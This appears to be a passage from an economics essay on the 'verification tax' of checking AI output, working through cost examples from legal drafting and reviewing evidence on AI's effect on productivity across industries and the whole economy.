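Frey calls the time spent checking AI output the "verification tax". The net gain is the time saved in producing a draft minus the time spent checking it. Suppose a lawyer takes 60 minutes to write a routine letter and 60 to write a section of a court filing, and AI drafts either in 5. If the letter takes 10 minutes to check, the lawyer saves 45 minutes. If the filing has 30 citations that take two minutes each to check, the lawyer loses 5 minutes. As an example of failed checking, Frey cites the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion containing fabricated citations that the opposing lawyers noticed.

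He expects AI to help where errors do little harm and results are easy to test. He uses this to explain why customer-support agents worked faster with AI while METR's experienced programmers worked more slowly. The risk grows when AI acts by itself, since a program that moves money can do more damage than one that writes text. Firms that hire fewer junior staff because AI can write first drafts may eventually run short of people able to check those drafts. Soto and colleagues cite some early evidence of reduced hiring, from research in which AI affected young workers more through slower recruitment than through layoffs.

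If Frey is right, AI would still depend on its domain even if a model had all the domain's knowledge. A programmer can run a test in seconds and a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, but a hospital may wait days to learn whether a sepsis warning was correct. Zeng and colleagues emphasize data and expertise, which account for part of this difference, but the speed and cost of finding out whether an answer was right should be considered separately.

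How much checking a firm needs to do depends on how often the AI makes errors and how much they cost. A check is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by its cost is greater than the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs $20 and an error costs $500. If 10 per cent of outputs contain errors, the expected loss per output is $50 and checking is worthwhile. If 1 per cent do, the expected loss is $5, and the firm can stop checking most outputs. Better models therefore remove the cost of checking for some kinds of work, but not where one error costs $100,000, because the expected loss at a 1 per cent error rate is still $1,000.

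Ordinary software can also do some of the checking. A program can confirm that a cited case exists, which would have caught the invented cases in the Sullivan & Cromwell filing, but not a real case cited for the wrong point. Firms already had to check the work of junior lawyers and analysts, so some of this checking predates AI. Frey's comparison also makes earlier tools look more reliable than they were, since plenty of what people found on the web was false. The slowdown he cites among programmers was measured with tools from early 2025, and METR's later trial found weak evidence of a speedup.

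Frey thinks institutions can lower the cost through audit trails, records of where a claim came from, and clear standards of care. He disagrees with the optimists largely about speed, because he expects courts, insurers and professional bodies to change much more slowly than the models do. That seems right for medicine and law, but less so for marketing, where firms already use AI most and an awkward sentence does little harm.

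### Productivity in the whole economy

American productivity figures are so far inconclusive. Frey notes that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, compared with roughly 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s. A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that adjusts for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment grew by only 0.2 per cent over the year.

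Carollo and colleagues also find that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and they attribute most of the recent improvement to causes that predate generative AI. They are more hopeful than Frey about the future and think large, lasting effects are likely. AI has already raised economic growth through spending on data centres, although imported equipment offsets much of that contribution.

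If AI's value depends on the industry, productivity should grow faster in the industries most exposed to it. Soto and colleagues compared three groups of industries and found that productivity has grown faster in information, finance and professional services than in less exposed ones such as construction and transport. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so the difference probably isn't due to AI. Highfill and Samuels found that AI raised productivity and saved inputs in their main model of American industries, but the result was less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

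The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year. A delay would fit both the productivity J-curve and Frey's bottleneck. As firms finish reorganising, measured productivity should rise in all kinds of work if the J-curve is the right explanation, but mainly in work that is easy to check if Frey's is.
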